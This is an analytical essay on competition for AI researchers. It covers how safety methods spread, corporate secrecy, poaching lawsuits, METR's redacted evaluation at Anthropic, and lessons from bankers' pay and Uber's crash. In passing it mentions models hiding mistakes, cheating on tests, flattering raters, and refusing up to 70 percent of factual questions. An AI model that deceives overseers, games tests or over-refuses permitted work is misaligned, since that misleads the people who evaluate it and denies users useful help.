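In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023. They identified about 1.2 million AI workers, defined as people with a job title or description containing a term such as "machine learning" or "neural network". They linked two companies if one had hired an AI worker from the other in the previous five years. In the resulting network, 2,189 listed companies had hired AI workers from 15,964 employers.

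For each hiring company, Wang and colleagues calculated the average share of staff working on AI at the companies its new hires came from. Suppose a retailer hires six AI workers from a company where 2 percent of the staff work on AI, and four from a company where 0.5 percent do. The average, weighted by the number of hires, is 1.4 percent. The researchers tested whether companies with a higher average sold more than others with similar capital, materials and staff.

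They did, but only slightly. Doubling the average was associated with about 0.35 percent more sales. By the researchers' measure, AI hiring contributed around 0.5 percent to productivity, compared with the 2 to 3 percent that earlier studies estimated for other information technology.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe AI spillovers as two to three times larger than those from other IT workers, because they adjust for the number of workers. AI workers were about 0.2 percent of the workforce and other IT workers about 2 percent. Dividing each effect by its share gives 2.5 for AI and between 1 and 1.5 for IT. So an AI worker seems to carry more useful knowledge than another IT worker, though AI workers as a group had less effect. This is uncertain, because the AI estimate fell by more than half once the researchers accounted for the hiring of other IT staff.

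The gains came from hiring people who had worked at companies that ran many experiments or had few layers of management. Hiring from other companies brought little or no benefit. Workers from the experimental or flat companies had held broader jobs, and they got larger raises when they moved. Frontier companies experiment constantly, so their former staff might be especially useful elsewhere. But the study's measure of flatness may partly reflect company size, because it divides headcount by the number of management levels and distinguishes at most twelve levels. A company with 60,000 employees and all twelve levels scores 5,000, which counts as far flatter than a start-up with 60 employees and three levels, which scores 20.

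Higher sales are also a poor sign of safety. If a new hire persuades her employer to spend an extra month testing a model, sales may fall, and her knowledge would appear worthless or harmful in the study. Most of the AI workers in the data did not work on frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't listed companies, so the data could include them as employers that people left but not as employers that benefited from hiring. The study is good evidence that workers take some AI knowledge with them when they change jobs, but it provides no evidence on whether that includes safety know-how.

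### How safety methods have spread

The history of particular methods is more informative about safety. In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The company then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed this version of the method together and published it in 2017. They used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

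Some of the six authors then changed employers. Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in early 2021, around the time Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. In the spring of 2022 both companies published papers on language models trained this way, and DeepMind followed in September. All three employed at least one of the original authors, so the method seems to have spread as researchers changed jobs.

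Meta's experience suggests that a rich company with skilled staff could use the method without hiring its inventors. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, which it had trained with the same basic method, although none of the six authors who introduced it worked there. Meta could read the earlier papers, and it used comparison data that Anthropic and OpenAI had made public, along with more than a million comparisons of its own. Hiring the inventors may have saved time, since Anthropic had a working assistant about a year after it opened. But Meta started later and had other priorities, so the time saved can't be estimated from the dates.

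Publication seems to have played an even larger part in spreading a method that Anthropic described in December 2022. A model criticised and revised its own answers using a written list of principles, and a model also replaced people in judging which answers were less harmful. Google researchers reported within a year that feedback from AI worked about as well as human feedback on several tasks. In 2024 OpenAI described a method in which a model grades answers against written safety rules. Few researchers had left Anthropic for its rivals by then, and people mostly moved from rivals to Anthropic, according to SignalFire's figures.

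Written safety policies are even easier to copy. In September 2023, Anthropic published rules for what it would do if its models developed certain dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within nine months. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments had pressed companies to write them, so hiring and imitation don't fully explain their spread.

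These examples suggest that the main ideas spread through published papers rather than poaching. They are weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, such as how to notice that a model has learned to flatter the people rating it. They are also biased towards publication, because a method that spread only through hiring would leave no papers for outsiders to trace.

### Limits on publication and internal access

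Companies publish less about their best models than they used to. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. The Washington Post reported that Google told its researchers in February 2023 to share their work only after it had gone into a product.

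Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules further, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report based on interviews with current and former researchers. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One researcher couldn't imagine the company now releasing anything like Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

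Some of the reported restrictions affected safety research directly. Staff said DeepMind had stopped work showing its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals, and had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security flaws, and said it publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem. People whose papers a company rejects may exaggerate its motives, and DeepMind still publishes a great deal. But the reported Gemini findings are the kind a company would most want to keep quiet, whether or not a rival could profit from them.

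Publication limits can also cause the departures that companies fear. Researchers build their reputations on papers, so those who can't publish have a reason to accept the next offer. A former DeepMind employee told the newspaper that being unable to publish could ruin a researcher's career.

AI companies restrict information internally mainly by limiting which employees know about particular work. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2023 that Anthropic let only a few people know about its most valuable methods for making training more efficient. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI staff working on its o1 model had to check that a colleague had clearance for the project before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI had also put some systems on computers with no outside connection and required fingerprint checks to enter certain rooms.

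Rønde's model predicts this behaviour when a company expects leaks, but it doesn't specify who the leaker is. Withholding information limits what both a foreign spy and an employee who will later join a rival can learn. No one outside these companies has shown that compartmentalization kept a safety tester from learning something she needed.

### Job interviews

A company can learn from a rival's researcher without hiring her. A candidate has to explain her past work to show that she is good, and the interviewers may know enough to infer what she leaves out. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the Chinese hiring boom, says that technical details leak most often through interviews, and that some candidates start describing their team's methods to a competitor at the first one.

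Chinese researchers call the knowledge of how to train a model a "recipe". It includes the size of the model, the mix of data, the order of training stages and the small tricks that make them work. A single full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, so even a job candidate's remark in an interview that an approach failed could save a company more than her salary. A company that interviews twenty people and hires two can learn from all twenty. A non-compete agreement doesn't prevent this, because it only restricts taking the job.

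The article gives examples of recipes that moved with people who did change jobs. ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had led some of Alibaba's work on models that handle both images and text, and he reportedly contributed to the success of ByteDance's video model, Seedance. A researcher who had contributed to Zhipu's models moved to Moonshot and worked on training its K3 model to write code, which had been one of Zhipu's strengths. The article argues that no company can stay ahead for long under these conditions, but the whole industry improves.

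A ByteDance employee said that the company's model-building group keeps two similarly capable teams in the most important areas, so that one can carry on if a competitor hires the other. This means that more people know each method, whereas secrecy would limit who knows it. The arrangement makes sense if the company expects leaks whatever it does and worries more about being unable to continue the work.

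Most of these claims come from recruiters and unnamed employees, who see many researchers change jobs but cannot count leaks. Job interviews could also spread safety know-how. A candidate might describe how she caught a model cheating on a test, but she would probably choose a success, and her failures might be more useful to the interviewer.

### Lawsuits over hiring

Apple makes a similar allegation about interviews in a suit it filed on July 10, 2026, against OpenAI, the hardware start-up io Products, which OpenAI bought, and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan. Tan spent 24 years at Apple and was a vice president. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), Apple says the two men used its confidential information to help OpenAI develop hardware and to get more such information from Apple employees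 who came for interviews. It also says they taught new recruits how to avoid scrutiny when leaving Apple.

In August, Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and it described "misappropriation at the organizational level" (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). OpenAI has replied that it isn't aware of any evidence that the complaint has merit, and the defendants have agreed to a forensic inspection (The Dispute Index, *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees*, 2026). OpenAI has also accused a former employee of taking confidential files to Apple, and it asked the judge for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims over an unreleased AI product (Law360, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

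On October 13, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI and the other defendants to produce some records quickly and allowed Apple to question three people under oath. Two weeks later, OpenAI had to hand over more information about its recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). These orders concern evidence, and the court has not decided whether anyone stole anything.

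The case is about consumer hardware, so it is only indirect evidence about AI research. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a closer case in August 2025, when it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok model before accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later it also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to get source code and methods for building data centres. OpenAI denied this and called the suit part of Musk's harassment of the company. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had not alleged enough misconduct by OpenAI itself, as opposed to by the people it had hired, but she allowed xAI to file a revised version.

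The dismissal of xAI's trade-secret claims against OpenAI shows that trade-secret law can do little to stop ordinary poaching. xAI could point to employees who had left and files it said they had taken, but it also had to connect these to something OpenAI did.

### Joint tests and shared warnings

Companies can share safety know-how without anyone changing jobs. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August.

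Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused as many as 70 percent of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts, which kept errors low but made the models less useful. Each company let the other publish unflattering results about its models. They could probably agree to this because neither had to reveal how it trained its models.

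Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to its Claude models, saying OpenAI had broken a rule against using them to build competing products.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that companies should do more of this kind of work directly with each other, including sharing reports of accidents and near misses. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement in March 2025 that lets members voluntarily share information about safety. Felstead notes that very few details of how this works are public.

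Confidential sharing could make companies more willing to disclose embarrassing failures. In the invented example described earlier, a company would lose $25 million by publishing an account of such a failure, mainly because of $60 million in embarrassment and legal risk. It would gain $35 million if it told only its rivals and nobody else ever found out. But regulators and the public would learn nothing from the failure, and outsiders can't tell whether the Forum's members share such accounts at all.

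Some companies worry that cooperation could break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead discusses four possible problems: agreements to limit output, fix prices or divide up a market, and the exchange of commercially sensitive information. Testing a rival's public model raises few of these problems, while an agreement to pause development raises more because it limits what companies produce. The American authorities published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in 2024. Anthropic asked that year for new guidance on safety work. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may discourage cooperation. But this fear can't explain why companies publish fewer papers, since publishing their own research requires no agreement with anyone.

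### What METR saw at Anthropic

Companies can also get around this conflict by showing their secrets to outside evaluators, who don't compete with them and can tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for letting staff from the nonprofit METR work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. It says that some information could help malicious users and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace but kept the right to require redactions.

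METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to late October 2026, and interviewed staff about fifteen times. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to test each one and correct mistakes.

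The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent.

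METR could state these conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR's agreement let it disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to withhold.

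In the clearest known case of rivalry preventing a safety disclosure, the withheld material includes an analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop progress from getting faster still, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders would need that analysis to judge how worried to be, but a competitor could use it to decide where to spend its money. Leaving out a few names or numbers wouldn't solve this problem, because both would rely on the same facts.

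Readers can partly check METR's main figure against public test scores, but these produce a wider range of estimates. Anthropic's own index of model ability gives an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see.

There are good reasons to trust METR. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. In November, it compared the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two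 and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without an outsider who could read both versions, the public would not have known that it was getting the more reassuring one.

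The redactions were also more serious than in some earlier reviews. The cuts to METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 removed details of a checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, but METR staff member Lucas Sato wrote that they did not affect the evaluation's conclusions or tone. That evaluation covered one model's behaviour. As evaluators start to examine how a company does its research, more of what they need to see will be valuable to competitors.

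Evaluators bring risks for companies too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Its staff also now know things about Anthropic that a rival would pay to learn, which gives rivals a reason to hire them. And evaluators need insiders willing to talk to them, who may be harder to find after OpenAI dismissed three researchers. One of the three says he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR.

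Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A committee or regulator could read the evidence without passing it to competitors, if it could keep the material secure and had someone able to understand it.

### How much of the secrecy comes from poaching

Companies give several reasons for withholding information, and a restriction often serves more than one. It helps to ask whom each restriction actually stops.

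| Restriction | Reason given or reported | Whom it stops |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays releasing its full GPT-2 model (2019) | Fear of misuse | Anyone who would download it |
| Google holds back papers until the work is in a product (2023) | Product competition | Readers |
| OpenAI leaves technical details out of its GPT-4 report (2023) | Competition and safety | Readers |
| Anthropic limits who knows its best training methods (2023) | Leaks | Its own staff |
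| DeepMind delays strategic papers (2025) | Product competition | Readers |
| OpenAI puts projects in compartments (2025) | Foreign spying | Its own staff |
| Anthropic redacts METR's evidence (2026) | Help to other developers | Readers |

Poaching is a weak explanation for why AI companies restrict what outsiders can read. A competitor can learn a method from a paper without hiring anyone, so a company would want to withhold the paper even if none of its researchers left. Frequent poaching should, if anything, make withholding less useful, because researchers who leave take their knowledge with them. The timing is also evidence against poaching as the main cause, since Google and OpenAI became more secretive within months of ChatGPT's success in late 2022, more than two years before Meta's largest offers. Poaching may still have contributed, since recruiters can also use a paper to find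 people to hire.

The fear of losing researchers to rivals is a better explanation for internal limits on who can see what, since these limits guard against people who might leave. But companies also face a threat from foreign states. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was involved with Chinese technology companies. A company worried only about cases like his would restrict access in much the same way as one worried only about losing researchers to Meta. Outsiders would need to know whether access rules tightened after researchers left for rivals or after security incidents to tell the motives apart, and companies don't publish those dates.

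Fear of misuse accounts for the smallest share of what companies now withhold about training, though it is a good reason to withhold instructions for defeating safeguards or test questions about weapons. Sutskever ranked it below competition in 2023, and Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because the material might help other developers. If product competition is the main reason companies limit publication, longer notice periods or lower pay for star researchers would do little to loosen those limits.

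## Does competition for staff make firms less careful?

A bidding war could make AI less safe even if every researcher spoke freely and no company kept secrets. Managers might overlook careless work by someone they are afraid of losing, and researchers might neglect work that other employers never see. Most of the theory about this comes from economists who wanted to explain why highly paid bankers took such large risks before the 2008 financial crisis, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

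### Moving on before the results arrive

*Seeking Alpha* (Acharya, Pagano and Volpin, 2016) models firms that compete for managers. Talented managers can earn high returns safely. Untalented ones can also earn high returns for a while, but only by taking risks that cause losses later. At first nobody, including the managers themselves, knows who is talented.

Some projects depend heavily on skill, unlike routine ones. A manager who finishes a difficult project reveals her ability. If she leaves early, the result depends partly on chance, so employers learn less about her.

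A numerical example in the paper shows why she might leave. Four managers in ten are talented. A difficult project earns 3 under a talented manager and 0.5 under an untalented one, while a routine project earns 1 under anyone. Under an untried manager, a difficult project earns 1.5 on average, so firms start everyone on one. The table shows her pay in the next period under these assumptions.

| | If the first project succeeds (40%) | If it fails (60%) | Average |
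|---|---|---|---|
| Managers can't change firms | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| She could leave but stays | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| She leaves before the result | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

In this illustration, when managers can't leave, each firm finds out who is talented, gives the others routine projects and pays everyone the same. Once managers can leave, rivals offer the talented ones 3, and no firm can afford to overpay the rest. The pay of a manager who stays then depends on whether she proves talented. Leaving early lowers her average pay but makes it more predictable, which a moderately cautious manager prefers.

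Projects suffer because every manager who moves gets another difficult one, although six in ten of these managers are bad at such work. More cautious managers are more likely to move, so their caution about pay leads firms to take more risk. Acharya and colleagues attribute the problem to slow learning about managers' ability, not to cheating. They also find that anything that makes moving harder reduces the problem, and that mobility can still do more good than harm if it gets people into jobs that suit them.

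An AI researcher might develop a training method that raises a model's scores but also teaches it to hide its mistakes. If the flaw takes a year to appear, she may already be using the method on a larger model at a rival company that hired her because of those scores. For this to happen often, flaws would have to emerge slowly and be hard to trace to one person. AI companies release models within months, so flaws emerge sooner, but their large teams make it harder to tell who was responsible.

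The model's prediction about pay fits AI less well. Competing firms are not supposed to tie pay to staying, because managers would choose employers without that condition. AI companies routinely tie pay to staying through unvested equity, though OpenAI moved in the predicted direction when it dropped its vesting cliff.

### Bonuses that attract talent and distort its work

*Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) considers employees with two kinds of task. Employers can reward work they can measure, such as sales, with a bonus, but they rely on conscience for work they can't measure, such as managing risk or helping colleagues. They also can't tell how able people are when they hire them.

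An employer with no competitors sets bonuses too low, because this lets it keep more of the profit. Competition corrects this at first. But as firms compete harder, they offer the most able people ever larger bonuses, and those people neglect whatever the bonus doesn't reward. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that competition benefits society up to a point and harms it beyond that.

In an invented AI version, safety testing is the task the company can't measure. Each month of work on a model's abilities adds 10 points to its test scores if a star does it and 4 if an ordinary researcher does. Each point is worth $100,000 to the company. If either researcher spends three months a year on safety testing, the company avoids failures that would cost it $3.6 million on average. Further testing adds nothing. Both care enough about safety to give up to $300,000 in bonus for each month of testing.

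| | First company's offer | Rival's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $6 million | $4.5 million |
| Bonus per point | $25,000 | $60,000 |
| Months a star spends on safety testing | 3 | 0 |
| A star's total pay | $8.25 million | $11.7 million |
| An ordinary researcher's total pay | $6.9 million | $6.66 million |
| Value of a star's work to her employer | $12.6 million | $12 million |

The rival can afford to pay a star much more than $8.25 million. But if it offered a higher salary, ordinary researchers would apply too, and it couldn't tell them from the stars. So it cuts the salary and raises the bonus, which appeals only to people who expect to score many points. Each month of testing would now cost the star $600,000, so she stops testing.

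She would keep testing if the bonus were just under $30,000 a point, but the rival couldn't hire her that way, because it couldn't pay her more than about $8.5 million without attracting ordinary researchers too. The rival therefore profits from a contract under which she produces $600,000 less value each year than she could. The public may lose more, since the example counts only what failures cost the company.

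Frontier companies pay mostly in shares, and a serious accident would reduce their value, so this pay discourages carelessness more than the example suggests. But the prospect of an outside offer can work like a bonus. Rivals can see which models score well and often know who trained them, but they can rarely see who tested thoroughly. A researcher who wants a good offer next year therefore has a reason to spend her time on what rivals will notice. This applies mainly to people who train models and have to check their own work, since safety specialists can win offers by being good at testing.

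### When a rival's bid weakens a firm that hired nobody

Thanassoulis (2012), in *The Case for Intervening in Bankers' Pay*, asks whether competition for bankers makes banks more likely to fail. Suppose a bank can absorb $50 million in losses and has promised its traders $15 million in fixed pay. It fails if it loses more than $35 million. When a rival tries to hire the traders, the bank raises their fixed pay to $25 million to keep them. The bank now fails if it loses more than $25 million, even though it has hired nobody and taken no new risks.

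Banks prefer to pay bonuses partly because they can cut them in a bad year, and pay is a large enough expense for this to matter. Thanassoulis (2013), in *Macroprudential Pay Caps*, notes that a bank's pay bill often exceeds 30 percent of its shareholders' equity and sometimes 80 percent.

Thanassoulis recommends limiting bonuses as a share of a bank's balance sheet, but warns that very strict caps would make banks more likely to fail. A bank that can't pay bonuses may have to promise higher salaries, which are harder to cut. Some evidence for this worry comes from the European Union, which in 2014 limited bankers' bonuses to one year's salary, or two with shareholders' approval. Banks responded by raising fixed pay, and Britain scrapped the cap in 2023.

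The model has limited relevance to AI safety because the risk it describes is bankruptcy, not a harmful product. Paying staff in shares also uses none of a company's cash. The argument is more relevant to a small start-up or nonprofit evaluator that pays mainly in cash, because if it has to match the offers its staff receive, it has less money left for computing power and tests.

### An agreement that let financial advisers take their clients

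The best evidence on whether competition for staff weakens discipline comes from American financial advisers. Their contracts usually barred them from soliciting their old clients after changing firms. In August 2004 Smith Barney, Merrill Lynch and UBS signed the Broker Protocol, agreeing not to enforce these restrictions against each other. A departing adviser could then take clients' names and contact details to any other member firm. More than 1,500 firms eventually joined, at different times, so economists can compare advisers before and after their employer signed.

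The agreement could have made advisers more or less careful. An adviser who can keep her clients has more reason to look after them, but a firm that owns the client relationship has more reason to supervise the adviser (Reuter, 2019).

Two studies reached opposite conclusions. *Property Rights to Client Relationships and Financial Advisor Incentives* (Clifford and Gerken, 2021) found that clients complained less, while *Unlocking clients* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2021) found more misconduct and higher fees.

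| | Clifford and Gerken | Gurun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1999–2016 | 2007–2016 |
| Main measure | All customer disputes | Misconduct, leaving out complaints that ended in the adviser's favour |
| Change after a firm joined | Down 42% | Up about 40% at firms with at least 100 advisers |

The 42 percent fall comes from a 2019 draft of the first study, *Investment in Human Capital and Labor Mobility*, and equals 0.29 percentage points a year. The fall was almost as large among advisers who worked for the same firm before and after it joined. The increase in the other study is about 0.2 percentage points, and some of that study's other estimates are smaller or too uncertain to rule out no change.

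Gurun and colleagues suggest that the studies' results differ because they count different things. They found no significant change in total complaints, and weak signs of a fall in unfounded ones, which clients later withdraw or an arbitrator rejects. An adviser who gives her clients more attention might well receive fewer unfounded complaints without being any more honest.

This doesn't settle the matter, because Clifford and Gerken report similar results with a broader measure of misconduct, close to the one Gurun and colleagues used. The studies also cover different years. Gurun and colleagues start in 2007 because their earlier records omit advisers who had already retired, which could distort comparisons. But they still found more misconduct when they included data back to 2003. The two results still conflict, and neither is firm enough to apply to another industry.

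Before joining the agreement, a large firm was about 23 percent more likely to force out an adviser the year after misconduct. After it joined, misconduct no longer made this more likely. Gurun and colleagues estimate that departing advisers take about 40 percent of their clients' assets with them, so a firm that fires one now loses a lot of business. The change was strongest in states where courts enforced restrictions on departing staff, as one would expect if the agreement caused it.

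However, the study counted an adviser as forced out only if she then spent at least 90 days out of work. An adviser who can take her clients to a new firm may find a job much sooner, so firms might have been firing as many people as before even though the data showed fewer dismissals.

If the finding is right, it complicates the argument that a shortage of researchers protects dissent. An AI company that badly needs to keep a star researcher may tolerate her carelessness as well as her criticism. A researcher who leaves has no clients to take with her, but colleagues might follow her, and she has knowledge that a rival wants.

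Clifford and Gerken's 2019 draft also reports that after advisers' firms joined, the advisers became 27 percent more likely to earn a licence useful at any firm, but about half as likely to earn the one needed to supervise others. Supervisors have to learn their own firm's procedures, which are less useful elsewhere. Researchers who expect to move every two years may likewise see little point in learning to run their company's internal safety reviews.

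Some of the largest firms later left the agreement. Morgan Stanley said the movement of brokers was one of its main reasons for leaving, according to InvestmentNews' *Broker protocol for recruiting a boon for clients*. The legal guide *Broker Protocol* notes that Citigroup and UBS, one of the agreement's founders, have also left.

### Who hires people with misconduct records

The threat of dismissal does less to deter carelessness if another firm will hire the person anyway. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) followed American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those who did found work in the industry within a year.

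Advisers with bad records tended to go to firms that paid less and whose existing staff had worse records. Competition among employers therefore left the penalty in place but concentrated careless people in firms that were less likely to correct them, even though anyone can look up an adviser's record online. AI has no such register, and a confidentiality agreement may stop a former employer from explaining why someone left. But there are few frontier companies and their researchers know each other, so a bad reputation may spread without a register.

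### Making bankers wait for their money

In 2009 the journalist Gillian Tett wrote that banks' pay committees felt "utterly trapped", because their stars would leave for whoever paid more. Acharya and colleagues quote her to describe the problem they try to explain with their model. After the financial crisis, regulators in several countries tried to make bankers share in losses that appeared later, and Britain went further than most.

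British banks have to hold back 40 to 60 percent of the bonuses of staff who can expose them to serious risk, and pay it over several years. They can cancel the unpaid part if problems emerge. Since 2015 they have also had to keep the right to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them. In October 2025 regulators cut the time the most senior bankers must wait to receive their full bonuses to four years, partly to make Britain more competitive.

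Bidding for staff let bankers escape financial penalties for their mistakes by leaving before anyone discovered them. When a banker changed jobs, her old bank usually cancelled her unpaid bonuses, and her new bank replaced them with an award that the old bank couldn't reduce or reclaim. In 2017 Britain required new employers to write contracts that let them cut or reclaim such an award if the old bank found that she had behaved badly or managed risk poorly. AI companies have no equivalent rule. When a rival replaces a researcher's unvested equity, that part of her pay also no longer depends on her old employer's share price.

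Since March 2017 British banks have also had to ask for references covering the past six years before hiring people for senior or risky roles. A former employer must report any disciplinary action for breaking the regulator's conduct rules, and must correct the reference if it later learns something serious. These rules are meant to stop the quiet rehiring that Egan and colleagues found in America.

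Evidence that these measures worked is limited. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, found that after the UK introduced its pay code, British banks contributed less to risk in the financial system, but more of their chief executives left voluntarily. Banks were changing in many other ways after the crisis, so the pay rules may explain only part of the reduction in risk.

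Laboratory evidence is cleaner, though participants play for small sums. In a study for the Bank of England, Harris, Tanaka and Soane (2020) found that people took less risk when they could lose a bonus after bad results. The effect weakened or disappeared when participants had to reach a demanding target to earn any bonus. A bank that competes for stars by promising huge rewards for exceptional results could similarly undo much of the benefit of bonuses that staff can lose.

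People may also shift their risk-taking to areas the rules don't cover. Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu (2015) studied American companies that had adopted rules letting them reclaim executives' bonuses after accounting errors. Managers at these companies manipulated the accounts less, but did more to improve reported profits by other means, such as cutting research spending. Bénabou and Tirole describe the same shift between measured and unmeasured behaviour.

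In 2020 the Bank of England's regulatory arm reported that about 95 percent of the firms it surveyed thought its accountability rules, which include references, had improved individuals' behaviour. But firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this, and the survey didn't measure the effect of references separately. Better evidence that records contain useful information comes from America, where Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) found that brokers who had managed to delete misconduct from their public records were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. An employer who saw the deleted entries would have had good reason to hesitate before hiring them.

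### Uber's self-driving cars

Uber's attempt to build self-driving cars is the clearest technology case of a company hiring aggressively from competitors and then having a fatal accident. In February 2015, Uber announced a research partnership with Carnegie Mellon University. By May it had hired about 40 people from the university's robotics engineering centre, including six lead researchers, according to The Wall Street Journal. Uber had offered some of them double their salaries and bonuses of several hundred thousand dollars.

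Google also had trouble keeping people. Bloomberg reported in 2017 that a generous bonus plan had made several early members of Google's car project so rich that they no longer needed the job. Google paid one of them, Anthony Levandowski, more than $120 million. He left in January 2016 and helped found Otto, a self-driving truck company. That August, Uber announced it would buy Otto for shares worth a reported $680 million and put Levandowski in charge of its self-driving work.

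Waymo sued Uber in February 2017 over documents that Levandowski had allegedly taken from Google. Uber fired him in May, after he refused to cooperate with its investigation. The companies settled during the trial in February 2018. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information in its cars, but denied that it had ever done so. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served the sentence.

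Charles Duhigg (2018) reported in The New Yorker that in 2011 Levandowski had taken one of Google's test cars on a route its software wasn't supposed to drive. A Google colleague riding with him suffered a serious back injury when the car swerved to avoid another vehicle. Google kept Levandowski for more than four years after that. This looks like the leniency towards valuable staff that Gurun and colleagues describe, though outsiders can't know how Google would have treated a less valuable engineer.

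Uber's purchase of Otto also brought in Robbie Miller, a manager in the truck business who worried about safety. On March 13, 2018, he emailed Uber executives and lawyers to warn that the company's cars were "routinely in accidents", according to The Information, which published the email that December. He wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February and that some backup drivers had not been properly vetted or trained. He urged Uber to test far fewer cars and to put two people in each, as it had until the previous autumn.

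Five days later, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The only person in the car, a safety operator named Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, reported in November 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision but never correctly predicted her path. Uber's software didn't allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and programmed its own system to wait a second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to step in.

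The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators ineffectively and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to machines that usually work. It attributed all three failures to an "inadequate safety culture". At the time, Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The board also blamed weak oversight by Arizona, and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

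Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The heaviest legal consequences of the crash therefore fell on one of the project's most junior employees, whom no rival had been trying to hire.

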